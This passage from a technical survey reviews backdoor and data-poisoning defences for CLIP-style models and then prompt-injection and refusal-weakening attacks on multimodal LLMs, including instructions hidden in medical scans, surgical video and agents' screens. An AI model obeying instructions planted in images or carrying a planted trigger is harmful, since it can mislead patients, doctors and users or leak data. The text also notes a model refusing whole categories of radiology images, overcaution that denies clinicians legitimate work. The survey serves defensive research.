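where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of picture $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from a picture to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.9 for the picture and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. A refinement called DAO also allows for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

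On a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, DAO detected a small patch with an AUC of 99.9%. The AUC dropped to 97% when the attacker added the patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned the target, so that no caption was false. With a vision transformer, the AUCs were 95% and 71%. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet for detection and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

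Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retraining made most triggers work less than 1% of the time and hardly changed accuracy. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, this discards 230,000 pairs to catch about 230 poisoned ones at the lowest poisoning rate. Removing 1% was enough for the patch trigger. The scoring took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the first model takes about 100 GPU hours.

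The method also found a set of similar birthday-cake pictures, all with the same caption, that appeared 798 times in data nobody had deliberately poisoned. Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a model classify any picture as this cake. The pattern worked on 92% of ImageNet pictures with their own model and 99% with a publicly released one. Such a search can also find effective patterns in models without a backdoor, but the patterns they found resembled the cake, which supports their view that repetition alone had created a trigger.

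Methods built for ordinary classifiers do worse. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) treats the examples with the lowest training loss as suspicious, because a classifier learns a trigger quickly. In contrastive training, a pair's loss also depends on the other pairs in the batch, so the loss is a noisy signal. ABL's AUC for the patch was 28%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Training without learning the false pairs

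A developer can also leave the poisoned pairs in the data and change the training. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of captions, about 2% of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each picture with the pool caption most similar to the picture instead of the picture's own caption. A photograph of a deer that the attacker has captioned as a truck will probably be matched with a caption about animals, because early in training its embedding is not yet near those of truck captions. Clean pictures mostly get a caption with the right meaning.

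In a test on a million image-caption pairs, a model trained the ordinary way misclassified 15 of 16 targeted pictures as the attacker intended, while one trained with RoCLIP misclassified 2. RoCLIP also reduced a backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. Besides using a caption pool, RoCLIP crops and recolours the pictures and varies the wording of the captions, and these alterations account for much of the protection. In a smaller experiment, the alterations alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.3%, and the caption pool alone cut it to 0.7%.

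The same team's second method, SafeCLIP, comes from *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) and tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the contrastive loss. It first trains each encoder on its own modality for five passes, which groups similar pictures together and similar captions together without linking pictures to captions. It then trains for one pass with the usual CLIP loss at a very low learning rate. After this pass, most clean pairs have a higher cosine similarity than the poisoned ones, and SafeCLIP puts the pairs with the highest similarities into a "safe" set.

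From then on, only the safe set contributes to the CLIP loss. The remaining pictures still train the image encoder and the remaining captions still train the text encoder, but separately. The safe set grows by 1% of the data after each pass. On a million pairs, the first selection kept about 11% of the data and cut the share of poisoned pairs from 0.05% to 0.0004%. With the single slow pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs remained in the safe set, compared with 12% without it.

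On 3 million image-text pairs, SafeCLIP reduced the success rates of five attacks from 58–100% to at most 0.3%. Its zero-shot accuracy, averaged over ten datasets, was 0.9 percentage points higher than ordinary CLIP's. A version of RoCLIP that replaces captions more often to withstand heavier poisoning was 9.7 points less accurate than ordinary CLIP.

SafeCLIP only has to keep poisoned pairs out of a small set early on, although errors do more harm as that set expands. It doesn't need to identify every poisoned pair, and its filter could not do so reliably. When Huang and colleagues tested the filter as a detector, its AUC on ResNet models ranged from 46% to 86% depending on the trigger.

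### CleanCLIP: retraining each encoder on its own modality

Most people who use CLIP never see its training data. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) assumes a defender who has a poisoned model and a smaller set of clean image-text pairs. Fine-tuning on those pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss does little to remove the backdoor. The clean pairs never contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't penalise the model's response to it.

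CleanCLIP adds a second term:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{own}}$$

$$L_{\text{own}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_j,\tilde u_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(u_j,\tilde u_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(w_j,\tilde w_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(w_j,\tilde w_k)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $u_j$ and $w_j$ are the embeddings of picture $j$ and its caption, and the tildes mark altered copies, such as a recoloured picture or a caption with a synonym in it. The first fraction rewards the image encoder for recognising a picture's altered copy among the other pictures in the batch. The second does the same for captions, and neither fraction compares a picture with a caption.

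In a backdoored model, a small patch outweighs the rest of the picture and places the picture's embedding near those of the target's captions. Learning to recognise altered copies of a picture seems to overwrite this shortcut, because the image encoder has to represent what the whole picture shows. The average cosine similarity between a picture and its triggered version was 0.19 in the poisoned model and 0.72 after CleanCLIP, close to the 0.80 of a model that had never been poisoned.

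The table gives attack success rates for models trained on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. The last row gives clean ImageNet accuracy for the model with the patch.

| Trigger | Before | CLIP loss only | Second term only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Pattern blended over the picture | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
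| Slight warping | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Patch, captions left true | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% |
| Clean accuracy | 19.1% | 18.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |

The second term removes the backdoor but also weakens the match between pictures and captions, while the CLIP loss preserves most of that match. Bansal and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it. CleanCLIP then lowered the patch's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and the model's accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

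The amount of clean data matters a good deal for patch triggers. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures removed all four backdoors almost completely, but it produces a classifier for those labels rather than a general CLIP model.

How well CleanCLIP works may also depend on how the model was pretrained. When Bansal and colleagues used the combined loss to pretrain on the poisoned data, three of the four triggers still worked 88 to 99% of the time. The second term groups the triggered pictures together, and the CLIP loss then ties the group to the false captions. A model trained this way already satisfies both terms while keeping its backdoor, so fine-tuning it with the same loss may do little to remove the backdoor. Their main repair experiments don't test this, because they all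 start from models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone.

### Choosing the clean data by suspected label

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, claim that fine-tuning repairs a poisoned model better when the data is chosen more carefully. Their method, EftCLIP, uses the poisoned CLIP model to identify the objects in a picture and a separate segmentation model to locate them. If CLIP lists "umbrella" first but the segmentation model can't find one, "umbrella" is probably the planted label. EftCLIP also records the other objects in such pictures and includes a larger share of captions about them in the fine-tuning data.

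On OpenAI's CLIP, EftCLIP reduced the attack success rate to 13.9% and kept accuracy at 58.2%, compared with 17.0% and 57.0% for CleanCLIP. On the model trained on 3 million pairs, the attack success rate was 9.7% with EftCLIP and 10.6% with CleanCLIP. The gains are small, and EftCLIP's "compact" fine-tuning set contained as many pairs as CleanCLIP's, 100,000 in one case and 250,000 in the other.

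Unlike CleanCLIP, the method also needs pictures that contain the trigger, because it can detect a false "umbrella" only in those. For the detection tests, Hossain and colleagues added the trigger themselves to 500 or 1,000 pictures, and identified 87 to 90% of them. A defender who kept suspicious uploads, or who still had part of the poisoned dataset, might have some triggered pictures, but someone who has just downloaded a model probably would not. The detection results also don't include a false-alarm rate for clean pictures, in which CLIP and a segmentation model can disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

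### Reconstructing a trigger split between image and text

A defender without triggered examples can search for the trigger. For each possible output, the defender looks for a pattern that makes the model give that output on many different clean inputs. If the model has a backdoor, the search should succeed unusually well for the planted output.

A search for the trigger fails on a dual-key backdoor if it covers one modality at a time. With the "wallet" backdoor from the previous section, a search over pictures could find the exact patch without activating the backdoor, because none of the test questions contains the trigger word. A search over words fails in the same way, because none of the test pictures contains the patch.

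Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, therefore search both at once. Because the fixed object detector can discard a patch, they add the image part of the trigger directly to the detector's box embeddings instead of the pixels. For a suspected answer $\tilde y$, the search is

$$\min_{t,\,f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\tilde y,\;F(q\oplus t,\;u+f)\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is a clean question, $t$ the added word, $u$ the box embeddings of a clean picture and $f$ the added pattern. The average runs over a few clean examples.

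Gradient steps can adjust $f$ but not a word, which is one reason that *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives for the difficulty of adapting image defences to text. TIJO uses the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and switches to the most promising:

$$t\leftarrow\arg\min_{t'}\;\big[e(t')-e(t)\big]^{\top}\nabla_{e(t)}L$$

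where $e(t)$ is the word's embedding. The method repeats the whole search for every answer on the model's list and records the lowest loss it reaches. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then decides which losses are suspiciously low.

Sur and colleagues tested TIJO on the TrojVQA models. The table shows the AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

| Backdoor | Search words only | Search image only | Joint search |
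|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 98% | 52% | 98% |
| Plain patch | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Optimised patch | 40% | 99% | 95% |
| Word and plain patch | 41% | 70% | 97% |
| Word and optimised patch | 43% | 57% | 86% |
| All dual-key models | 46% | 67% | 92% |

The joint search detects single-trigger models almost as well as the other searches do, and it is the only one that works well on dual-key models. An older check that analyses the weights reached 60% on all the dual-key models. Adding the pattern to only the highest-scoring box, instead of all 36, reduced the joint search's AUC from 92% to 72%.

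Sur and colleagues found a combination that changes the answers even for many clean models, so finding one does not prove that a model has a backdoor. A classifier based on how often the reconstructed trigger worked had an AUC of only 53%. The loss separated backdoored from clean models better, although some clean models also had losses near zero. TIJO also assumes that the attacker has not altered the object detector, and it has not been tested against backdoors designed to resist it.

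### Screening inputs during use

Someone who can't retrain a model can still try to reject triggered inputs. STRIP, an older method for classifiers, alters an input in several ways and measures how much the prediction varies. The label for an ordinary picture changes as more of the picture disappears, while a trigger tends to keep the label the same. An extension of STRIP covers text and other inputs, but Sur and colleagues argue that it would miss dual-key triggers because it still treats each modality separately. Rejecting triggers that arise in normal use, like those in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, would also mean rejecting legitimate work.

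Liang and colleagues compared five such detectors, including BDetCLIP, which varies the text prompts for CLIP instead of the picture. The detectors easily recognised simple patches and warping but did little better than chance on BadCLIP++.

### How the defences fare against BadCLIP++

BadCLIP++ survives both CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP, a variant that adds finer changes to the captions' meaning. Defences used during training did no better, with one exception. The table gives attack success rates. ABL and UBT are unlearning methods, which look for suspicious examples and train the model to forget them.

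| Defence | Fixed patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 96.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| UBT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 91.1% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

UBT removes the first two backdoors completely but barely affects the third, so testing only on older attacks can be misleading. RoCLIP's 91% on a simple patch contradicts the 0% reported in its own paper. The RoCLIP models here have a clean accuracy of 58%, so they evidently started from an already trained CLIP model, while the original experiments trained from scratch. RoCLIP uses the ordinary loss in most passes, and a trained model may need only a few of those to learn a trigger.

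Liang and colleagues are probably too harsh in dismissing SafeCLIP for its clean accuracy of 15 to 21%. SafeCLIP reached only 21% even on unpoisoned data, and the undefended models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch on 3 million pairs reached 19%. If Liang and colleagues also trained SafeCLIP from scratch, as seems likely, the small dataset explains most of the low accuracy. The practical drawback is that SafeCLIP has to be used from the start of training, so it can't help someone who downloads a poisoned model.

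Filtering the data before training did not solve the problem either. One filter, DAO, detected 78% of the pairs with a fixed patch and 68% of the BadCLIP++ pairs. Another, PSBD, detected 94% of the fixed-patch pairs but 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ pairs, while wrongly flagging half of the clean data. The data contained 1,500 poisoned pairs, so a filter that detects 68% leaves about 480, and far fewer than that can plant a simple backdoor in a model of this kind.

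### Multimodal LLMs

None of the success rates above comes from a multimodal LLM. Researchers have begun to build defences for these models, mostly for the fine-tuning stage, where the developer at least holds the data. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) addresses the common setup in which the developer freezes the main network and trains only small added components, called adapters. Fine-pruning, an older repair that removes some of a network's units and then retrains it, doesn't fit this setup. The paper tests its defence on Otter-MPT-1B, a small open model.

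*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) also acts during fine-tuning. It assumes that each batch contains at most one poisoned example, which is hard to detect statistically. The method alters blocks of the images and constrains the model's behaviour across the different versions, without trying to identify the poisoned example. This aims to break the link between trigger and reply while preserving normal replies. The approach suits triggers confined to part of an image. Changing the image would not remove a trigger word from the question, however, and words were more reliable triggers than images in *BackdoorVLM*.

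Defences for language models may therefore matter as much as those for CLIP. In backdoored versions of BERT, a small text model, the trigger word draws attention away from the rest of the sentence, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that uses this shift to identify backdoors. The detector was tested on models that classify sentiment, a much narrower task than answering questions about pictures.

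Trigger reconstruction is harder to transfer. TIJO tries every answer on a fixed list, but a multimodal LLM has no such list, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token replies. A defender could still search for a few likely effects, such as refusing every request, but would miss a planted sentence they did not think to test. The attacker may also have planted an idea rather than specific words, as when BadVision makes a model describe the same cat in different ways.

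Closed training data rules out other methods. A customer can't run an outlier detector on pairs the developer hasn't published, or apply SafeCLIP to training that has already finished. CleanCLIP needs the model's weights and a text encoder matched to the image encoder, but LLaVA discards that text encoder. A defender could apply the image half of CleanCLIP's second term to LLaVA's image encoder, but this would shift the embeddings that the connector and language model learned to use, and might damage ordinary replies as well as the backdoor.

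A developer who uses a borrowed encoder unchanged can check it much more simply, by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with that of the original release. This would expose an encoder altered by BadVision without any search for a trigger. The check doesn't help if the original was already poisoned, and it can't be used on an encoder that someone has legitimately fine-tuned.

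## Attacks that depend on instruction following

An attack on a captioner or on CLIP can only make the model produce a false caption, a false label or a bad search result. A multimodal LLM can make the same errors, but it also follows instructions, refuses some requests and, when connected to tools, can send an email or click a button. Some of the backdoors in multimodal LLMs exploited these abilities, but planting them required access to the model or its training data. An attacker can also exploit these abilities using only an image.

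Instruction following makes possible the two attack goals in Jain and colleagues' survey that had no counterpart in earlier image-text models, control and safety. The usual way to take control is prompt injection, which places instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or a photograph, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The victim is normally the user. An attack on safety uses an image to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and the attacker is often the user.

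Accuracy is a poor measure of either. Suppose the photograph of the red bus contains an instruction to end every reply with a certain link. The model can correctly answer "red" and still add the link, so a test that checks only the colour would miss the attack.

### Commands in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether injected instructions could make a model overlook cancer. They used equal numbers of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopic pictures and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions. The instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. It appeared in the text prompt, in the medical image or in another image sent just before the medical one. A doctor then judged whether each reply missed the lesion.

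| Model | Recognised the organ | Missed the lesion, no attack | Missed the lesion, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 74% | 41% | 92% |

The study consisted of 594 attacks, although the sample sizes given for the last column add up to only 509. Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in the percentage of lesions missed, which ranges from 33 to 67 percentage points. This measure understates how often the attack changed a correct answer. GPT-4o found 78% of the lesions without an attack, so an increase of 67 points means that it missed about 86% of the lesions it had previously found, assuming that it still missed the rest.

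The table combines results for all three positions of the instruction, so it doesn't measure the effect of images alone. Instructions in the text prompt and in the image were both harmful in most cases, while those in an earlier image were less harmful. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that a person would hardly notice worked about as well as large, clear text. The Claude models did better when the text had low contrast. Claude 3 Opus then missed only 14% of lesions, fewer than without any attack, which suggests that the model could not read the instruction and that results for such small groups are noisy.

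Clusmann and colleagues also tried three mitigations. They reminded the model to follow the highest ethical standards, had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, and combined the two. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited. For that model, the ethical reminder reduced successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% of 54 scenarios. The second copy probably helped little because it had the same weakness as the first.

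These models are several generations old, but a later study found similar problems in video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips from operations and endoscopies. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL when misleading text was visible throughout the clip. Accuracy fell less when the text appeared only briefly.

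The attack also caused false alarms. When the added text claimed there was bleeding in clips that showed none, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. The oncology study could not test for these because every image contained a tumour.

Although the surgical study calls all its attacks prompt injection, a caption such as "No bleeding detected" contains no command. It is closer to a false label on an object, which also works on CLIP. This distinction affects the interpretation of a further test, in which the models had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. The injected text made these intermediate answers less accurate too, and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that it disrupts perception. But the same result might occur if a model accepted the false statement and wrote intermediate answers to match it.

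### Agents that read screens

An agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface usually receives the screen as an image. Anyone who can put text on that screen, for instance by sending an email, can try to give the agent instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, made up of 1,804 attacks collected in public competitions and designed to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. The overall rate was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most others.

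An earlier Anthropic model did much worse in a different test. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

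$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.178$, this reaches about 95% after 15 attempts and is practically 100% after 200. The observed 78.6% is lower, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others.

The difference between 78.6% and 4.1% doesn't measure progress between the two models, because the attacks and the number of attempts differed. A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was almost immune in coding tasks. But an attack program trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and given 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. Detectors for injected instructions reduced this to 18. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact task or get so many attempts.

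None of these tests isolates the effect of images. Tasks in a graphical interface differ from coding tasks, so their higher success rate doesn't prove that models follow instructions more readily when the instructions appear in images.

Developers now combine detectors with limits on what an agent can do. Anthropic checks incoming material for injected instructions and, in its coding product, separately blocks dangerous actions. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar arrangement, in which fixed rules outside the model limit which web addresses it may open or send information to. Google says it uses these rules because no detector catches every injection.

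Sun and colleagues' argument for limiting bandwidth hardly applied to CLIP, but it is relevant to these attacks. They measure bandwidth as the entropy of the actions a system allows. An agent with 16 equally likely actions has $\log_2 16=4$ bits, and restricting it to four leaves 2 bits. But entropy does not account for how harmful each action is. If one of the four remaining actions is sending a file to any address, the attacker can still do almost as much harm. Google's rule about addresses limits that action directly.

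### Images that weaken refusals

Jain and colleagues observe that safety training is usually strongest for text, which leaves images, sound and video less well covered. They cite work by Qi and colleagues in which one altered image weakened a model's refusals across many requests. In other studies, harmful requests often succeeded when spoken, and video attacks got past defences that worked on single images.

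The image encoder also affects how often these attacks succeed. In the tests described earlier, under the largest image changes, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 harmful requests with its CLIP encoder and 23 with FARE, using the same language model. But LLaVA with FARE also complied with some requests when the image was unaltered, so its refusals were unreliable even without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image that works on one model often fails on another.

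Current models also fail to refuse some harmful requests when there is no image designed to weaken their refusals. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, on 112 harmful tasks on a computer. Without additional safeguards, it refused about 86% of them, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 5. A test of image attacks therefore needs a baseline without an attack, like the one in the oncology study.

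Refusing whole categories of images is a poor substitute. Clusmann and colleagues had to exclude Gemini 1.5 from their main experiments because its safeguards prevented it from analysing radiology images. Such refusals block instructions injected into a scan, but they also prevent radiologists from using the model to analyse scans. In the surgical study, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted every video.

### Inherited causes and new ones

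Jain and colleagues trace attacks on multimodal LLMs to weaknesses in how the models process each modality, combine modalities, follow instructions and reuse trained components. These models inherit the sensitivity of image encoders to small pixel changes and the weaknesses of shared embedding spaces from earlier models.

The main new cause is that multimodal large language models don't firmly separate data from instructions. Older question-answering models encode the question separately from the picture, so words in the picture can bias the answer but can't replace the question. In a model like LLaVA, the picture and the question enter the language model as one sequence. Markers may show where the picture begins and ends, but only training teaches the model to describe a sentence in the picture instead of obeying it. Jain and colleagues conclude that instruction following is a weakness when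 a model can't reliably judge the intent and authority behind an instruction.

To separate the causes, the table shows which of five kinds of attack would still work if either weakness were fixed completely.

| Attack | Would a robust encoder stop it? | Would a firm boundary stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes that cause a wrong description | Yes | No |
| A readable false label | No | No |
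| A readable command | No | Yes |
| Small pixel changes that make the model use a tool | Yes | Probably |
| An image that weakens refusals | Sometimes | No |

A robust encoder doesn't stop a readable command, because the attack works only if the model reads the words correctly. Jain and colleagues include visual and textual processing among the causes of the oncology attack, but the encoder may not have made any error. Better reading may increase the risk, given the earlier finding that models with better text recognition were more susceptible to printed instructions.

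A firm boundary between instructions and data doesn't stop a false label, because the label is data and the model's error is to treat it as true. The boundary also doesn't stop most attacks on refusals. In these attacks, the harmful request comes directly from the user, who has the authority to give instructions, so the model has to assess the request itself.

Attacks that misuse a model's tools can exploit both the encoder's sensitivity to pixels and the language model's ability to turn its input into actions. For example, Jain and colleagues describe experiments by Fu and colleagues in which altered images made a model use tools, such as a calendar, that the user's harmless request did not call for. In work by Gu and colleagues, a single altered image compromised many agents because they had the same weaknesses in perception and instruction following.

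Jain and colleagues also review attempts to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material. One method gives the model the two through separate channels and trains it to follow only the trusted instructions. Another checks that an image fits what the application expects before the model processes it. For example, a hospital could reject scans with unexpected text, but it could not reject all scans with text, because real scans often carry names, dates and measurements. Attackers may evade detectors that look for malicious instructions by rephrasing an instruction or spreading it over several steps.

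### Models that combine image and text more deeply

If weak encoders cause many of the inherited problems, models that rely less on a separate encoder might be safer. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models in three groups. The four "alignment-era" models are LLaVA-1.5 and three others built like it. The seven shallow-fusion models were trained jointly on images and text at large scale, but the image still enters the language model only once. In the seven deep-fusion models, image information enters at several layers, or image and text share layers from the start.

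Zhang, Li and colleagues call the second and third groups native, so they do not limit the term to models without a borrowed encoder. None of the 18 meets their strictest definition, a single network with no distinct image encoder. The audit therefore shows the effect of deeper fusion but not of removing the encoder entirely.

Each model answered 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other pictures. Three attacks perturbed pixels with a budget of 8/255 and full access to the weights. One moved the encoder's embeddings, another lowered the probability of the whole correct answer, and the third, MANTIS, concentrated on the first token where the correct answer and a chosen wrong one differ. Two other attacks added a wrong answer as readable text. One laid the text over the picture, and the other used an image editor to blend it in, for instance as a chart annotation. The table gives average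 success rates on questions that the models had answered correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Alignment-era | Shallow fusion | Deep fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, encoder's embeddings | 45.2% | 40.7% | 16.5% |
| Pixels, whole answer | 69.0% | 54.2% | 39.8% |
| Pixels, first differing token (MANTIS) | 88.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Text laid over the picture | 26.5% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Text blended into the picture | 15.3% | 34.5% | 28.2% |
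| At least one of the five | 97.0% | 88.4% | 75.6% |

The results in the first row give reason to doubt the assumption that an attacker who can fool the encoder can usually fool the whole model. But the model family seems to matter more here than the depth of fusion. In the deep group, the encoder attack succeeded 9 to 12% of the time on the six Qwen models and 50% on Gemma 4. Among the shallow models, the success rate had already fallen from 72% on Qwen-VL-Chat to 18% on Qwen2-VL, while it was 38% and 45% on the two Gemma 3 models.

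In another experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested where the error enters. For answers that a pixel attack had changed, they restored the language model's internal states, from the first layer up to a chosen depth, to their values for the clean picture. This recovered the right answer at some depth in 92% of cases for alignment-era models, but in only 26% for deep-fusion models. They attribute the difference to image information that re-enters at later layers. If so, cleaning the input at one point would protect deep-fusion models less. The 26% figure is puzzling, though, because restoring every layer should bring back at least the first token of the clean answer.

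With readable text, the models that read the overlay better were misled by it less often, which challenges the idea that better reading makes a model easier to mislead. When asked to read the overlaid text, alignment-era models recovered it 39% of the time and deep-fusion models 81%. When answering the original question, alignment-era models gave the false answer 22% of the time and deep-fusion models 12%. The deep-fusion models also gave the overlay a disproportionate share of their attention, so they had evidently detected it.

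This doesn't establish that deeper fusion protects against false labels. One alignment-era model, BLIP-2, was misled by the overlay 69% of the time. Without BLIP-2, the group's average falls from 26.5% to about 12%, slightly below the deep-fusion average. Blending the text into the picture also more than doubled the attack's success rate on deep-fusion models, so their resistance depended partly on the overlay looking out of place. Some of these failures are hard to call errors of perception, since a person might also be misled by a chart with two conflicting figures.

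The last row of the table counts a question as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds:

$$\widehat R=\frac{\big|\bigcup_a S_a\big|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of questions the model originally answered correctly and $S_a$ the subset on which attack $a$ succeeds. If one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, another on 30, and they overlap on 10, the risk is 60%. More attacks can only raise this figure, so it is a lower bound on the real risk.

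Adding MANTIS and the blended text to the other three attacks raised the risk by 10.6 percentage points for alignment-era models and 25.1 for deep-fusion models. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that older tests miss more in newer models. But the three older attacks had already succeeded on 86.4% of the alignment-era models' questions, which left at most 13.6 points to gain. The new attacks succeeded on about 78% of the remaining questions for alignment-era models, compared with 51% for deep-fusion models.

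The evidence against relying on a single attack is stronger. Eight of the 18 models moved at least three places when the ranking used all five attacks instead of the usual attack on the whole answer. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters fell from second place to seventh.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured only wrong answers, and they note that commands in images need a separate test of whether the model complies. A model that ignores a false answer printed on a banner may still follow an instruction printed there, because the rest of the picture can contradict the answer but usually contains nothing that contradicts an instruction.
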